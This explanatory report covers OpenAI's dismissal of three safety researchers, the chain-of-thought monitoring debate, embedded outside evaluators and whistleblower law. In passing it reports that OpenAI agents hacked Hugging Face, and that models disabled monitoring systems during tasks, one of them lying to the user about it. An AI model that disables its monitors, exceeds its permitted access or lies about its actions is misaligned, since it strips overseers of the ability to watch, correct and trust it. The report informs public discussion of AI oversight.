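The researchers described their work in a letter published on 8 October (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. He had been trying to find out why monitoring had become harder with OpenAI's Astra models. He was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, when OpenAI let METR investigate how the company's agents had hacked Hugging Face.

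Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. At OpenAI he worked on similar tests, took part in the Hugging Face investigation, and promoted an agreement between companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. She helped run OpenAI's programme on safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The letter also credits her with coining "pacing", the word the July letter made popular.

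Before they joined OpenAI, the three had worked together on a paper arguing that chain-of-thought monitoring was valuable and easy to lose, so OpenAI knew their views when it hired them. They kept expressing those views in public. Mowshowitz reproduces a post in which Korbak called himself "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and another in which he said he was very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone.

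### The search for a leak

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the leaker.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI's security team then called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

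According to Balesni, the investigators named the outsider as Ryan Greenblatt and suspected him of being the leaker. Greenblatt denies this. He was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, and had drafted a proposal asking companies not to build models that hide their reasoning. METR had also hired him on contract to help read the records of the Hugging Face hack, as part of an investigation that OpenAI had approved. He was therefore working on that investigation while campaigning about the designs OpenAI wanted to keep secret, so some messages to him could be part of Korbak's job and others could fall outside it.

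The researchers say they never received a written explanation. This is what they report being told, and how they answer it:

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way, through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the policies |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared |
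| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

### What OpenAI says, and what nobody outside can check

OpenAI's research leaders said in a statement on 9 October that the three researchers had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). They added that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem was wider than their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

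OpenAI has not said publicly what any of the three did. It told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It also said that Wang's access to the executive's inbox was not in itself a problem, which makes it harder to see what her offence was. She says she never shared what she saw.

Neither side disputes that Korbak used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, that Wang had an executive's email in her inbox, or that OpenAI wanted its safety staff to work with outside evaluators. They disagree about whether anyone passed on confidential information and whether the researchers' views on safety influenced the decision to dismiss them.

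Outsiders can't settle either question. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cited a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, but the company has never confirmed this or named the recipient. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use the disappearing messages as evidence, because they no longer exist.

There are innocent reasons for OpenAI to say so little. Employers generally keep personnel matters private, and under at-will employment it didn't need to give a reason at all. Mowshowitz suggests OpenAI may also be wary of explaining itself after it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly why, and the explanation made it look worse. If OpenAI responded by explaining less, that was bad for its remaining staff, who now can't tell what to avoid.

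Korbak thinks OpenAI fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI had tolerated his public complaints and given him one of its most sensitive safety jobs, which is the main evidence against his view. The main evidence for it is that OpenAI dismissed three prominent advocates of the same cause in the same hour, for reasons that seem to have little in common. But a single leak inquiry that found different violations on their phones and computers would also have led to three dismissals at once.

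Balesni said part of him wished that OpenAI had merely botched its inquiry because people were paranoid and short of sleep after a difficult summer (The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*). This less sinister explanation fits the known facts about as well as either official version.

### Colleagues outside the company, or competitors' sources

The dispute reflects two reasonable ideas about what employees should do with what they know. Safety researchers generally think that a lab shouldn't check its own work. Many of them have moved between labs, evaluators and government institutes, as Balesni and Wang had. The person who best understands a problem may work somewhere else, and asking that person is an ordinary part of good research.

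A technology company treats its internal information as property. Details of a model's design might save a rival months of work and a lot of money, and an employee who shares them can't take them back. From this point of view, an outside expert who talks to staff at several labs is a risk even if the expert is honest, because people reveal things by accident.

Speaking up about safety conflicts most sharply with keeping company secrets when the subject is model architecture. Whether a new design hides a model's reasoning is one of the most important things a safety researcher could want to discuss with outsiders, but it is also close to the most valuable secret a lab has. Balesni tried to avoid this conflict by removing the secrets from his proposal before sharing it, but he and his employer may have disagreed about what counted as a secret.

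OpenAI says its policies are clear and the researchers say they aren't, and both could be partly right. A rule against sharing confidential information through unapproved channels is easy to understand. But an employee can't tell from it whether Signal is an approved channel for messaging a contractor who works for an evaluator that OpenAI itself invited in. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was making up its policies as it went along.

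OpenAI had already had this argument in 2024, when it dismissed Aschenbrenner. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said that his discussions with people outside the company were normal practice there. OpenAI therefore had time, and good reason, to write down what normal practice was before the argument came up again.

A company can tell its staff which information they may not share, as Anthropic did in October when it agreed to give METR's staff much the same access as its own employees. It told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures. The rule is strict and blocks discussion of the subject Balesni cared about, but an Anthropic researcher who disagrees with it can argue for changing it and talk freely about everything else in the meantime.

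A vague rule can silence people even if no manager wants it to. Suppose a researcher has $5 million of unvested shares and thinks there is a 2% chance that calling an evaluator about a problem will get them fired. The expected cost of the call is $100,000, and the researcher gains nothing personally by making it. Many people would put it off, wait for advice from the legal department, or decide that the evaluator will probably find the problem anyway. If everyone who knows about the problem reasons like this, the evaluator never hears of it. A written rule that cut the chance of being fired to one in 10,000 would reduce the expected cost to $500.

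### What the researchers asked for

Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to the three bodies that advise on or oversee safety at OpenAI. They didn't ask for their jobs back. They asked the company to:

1. keep its promise to place outside safety assessors inside the organisation, and not use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR
2. preserve people's ability to monitor its most capable models
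3. support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere, with clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations

OpenAI said it strongly agreed with all three. Wang replied, "Let's see how that pans out." Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI would have said the same whether it meant it or not, so its agreement meant little until it did something that required a sacrifice.

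OpenAI has kept working with METR, so the researchers' most specific fear has not come true. On 16 November it announced agreements with four outside assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within agreed limits. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

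The arrangements are temporary. Apollo is sending six people for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). On 12 September, Sam Altman had promised evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible organisations, but thought the pilots fell well short of Altman's pledge.

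Under its terms, Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unflattering.

The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from having one employee's mistake published as fact. But if somebody tells Apollo something damaging, Apollo may have to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If only four people knew, the company could probably guess who had talked. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", and the rule does little to reassure them.

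The second request will be harder to meet than the first. The Hans India reported that OpenAI had disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks. In one case, the model reportedly lied to the user about it. OpenAI says monitoring needs a commitment from the whole industry, and Balesni was working on that kind of agreement when OpenAI dismissed him.

### Whether people have become afraid to speak

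Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or to raise safety concerns. He is well placed to hear this, but he is also a party to the dispute, and people who sympathise with him are the most likely to contact him.

Mowshowitz noticed that nobody at OpenAI had commented publicly on the dismissals. A month earlier, several senior researchers at Anthropic had supported Jacob Coxon by name within days of his resignation. The comparison may be unfair to OpenAI, because Korbak's colleagues would have been commenting on an investigation whose evidence they hadn't seen, while Coxon's were giving their own opinions about AI.

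Some staff still spoke to Axios anonymously in November about their fears over unreleased models. People may have learned from the dismissals to hide their names rather than keep quiet, but lab employees were speaking to reporters anonymously long before October.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company. The request shows how the dismissals looked from outside and may encourage nervous employees, but it is not evidence of how those employees feel.

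OpenAI could produce better evidence. It knows how often its safety staff contacted outside evaluators through approved channels in August and in November, and how many concerns they raised internally. A sharp fall after 1 October would suggest that staff had become frightened, unless they needed less contact because the Hugging Face investigation had ended. An anonymous survey would help to distinguish between these explanations.

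### What the law protects

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said it looked as though OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. He may be right in the everyday sense of the word, but its legal meaning is narrower. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, said existing law protects Californian whistleblowers when they go to the government or law enforcement, or raise the matter inside their company. He knew of no law that protects an employee who gives information to a private organisation or the press (Nolan).

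California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, adds protections for AI workers. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its whistleblower rules cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. A safety researcher would normally qualify, but a recruiter or a contractor would not.

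The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53, for example by making false statements about how it manages such risks. A catastrophic risk broadly means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

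The employee can then report it to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The company may not punish the employee for reporting, or use a contract or policy to prevent it. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report on what they are doing about it.

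All three researchers probably did the kind of work that SB 53 covers, but the law does not protect disclosures to METR or Greenblatt. If OpenAI dismissed the researchers for what they told these outsiders, SB 53 would not help them, however serious the danger they described.

Their complaints inside OpenAI, however, could each count as a protected disclosure if it concerned a sufficiently specific danger. Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and Korbak says he complained that METR wasn't getting enough access. Whether either complaint was specific enough would be open to argument, because the worry that future models may be harder to monitor is more general than the worry that a particular model is helping someone to build a weapon.

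If one of the researchers sued under SB 53, they would have to show that a protected report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway for legitimate reasons. To do that, it would need to produce details it has not made public, so a lawsuit might be the likeliest way for outsiders to find out what happened.

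Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties proposed a broader national law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to the public. A worker who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, and workers could not sign these rights away in an employment contract.

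The bill went to a Senate committee and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. It would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company, but like SB 53, it would not have protected a Signal chat with Greenblatt.

Bullock thought the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private groups. A good argument for this is that an employee could otherwise hand a company's secrets to any organisation that described its purpose as safety. The argument for protecting such disclosures is that METR has many people who could interpret a strange result from a training run and the government has few. A law could address both points by protecting disclosures only to evaluators that the government had approved and bound to secrecy. The Right to Warn letter asked for something similar in 2024, a channel to a suitable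 independent organisation.

### What the companies promise

In October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. The policy offers staff an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation against people who report in good faith, and states that staff can go to a government agency without asking the company first.

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said staff could anonymously tell the executive in charge of the policy if they thought the company was breaking it, and promised to protect them from retaliation. Complaints about that executive could go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public, and not to keep any of these clauses secret.

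Promises like these address the abuses of 2024, and OpenAI's reversal that year seems to have made a difference. Korbak, Wang and Balesni were criticising the company under their own names within about a week of losing their jobs. Before May 2024, a departing employee who did that risked losing their vested equity.

But neither company's policy would have settled the argument in October. A hotline is for reporting problems, whereas Korbak and Balesni were mostly doing technical work with people outside the company. A ban on retaliation applies only if the company was retaliating, and OpenAI says it acted for another reason. The right to criticise a company in public also does not include sharing its confidential information.

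In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in older dangerous industries. The overall scores were low, from 8% to 35%. Anthropic got 90% for speak-up culture, meaning whether staff have safe ways to report problems, but only 50% for risk culture, meaning whether attention to risk is part of everyday work.

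The scores measure written commitments rather than conduct. A company can score highly on speak-up culture by describing a good anonymous channel, even if nobody dares to use it, and can lose marks for not documenting an excellent habit of open argument. The 90% predates Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its policy.

Judging a company's conduct would require different evidence, such as how many concerns staff raised, how long the company took to answer, what it changed as a result, and whether the people who raised them still worked there two years later. Large developers should already have some of this, because SB 53 requires them to brief their officers and directors every quarter on the reports they receive, though it does not require them to publish the figures.
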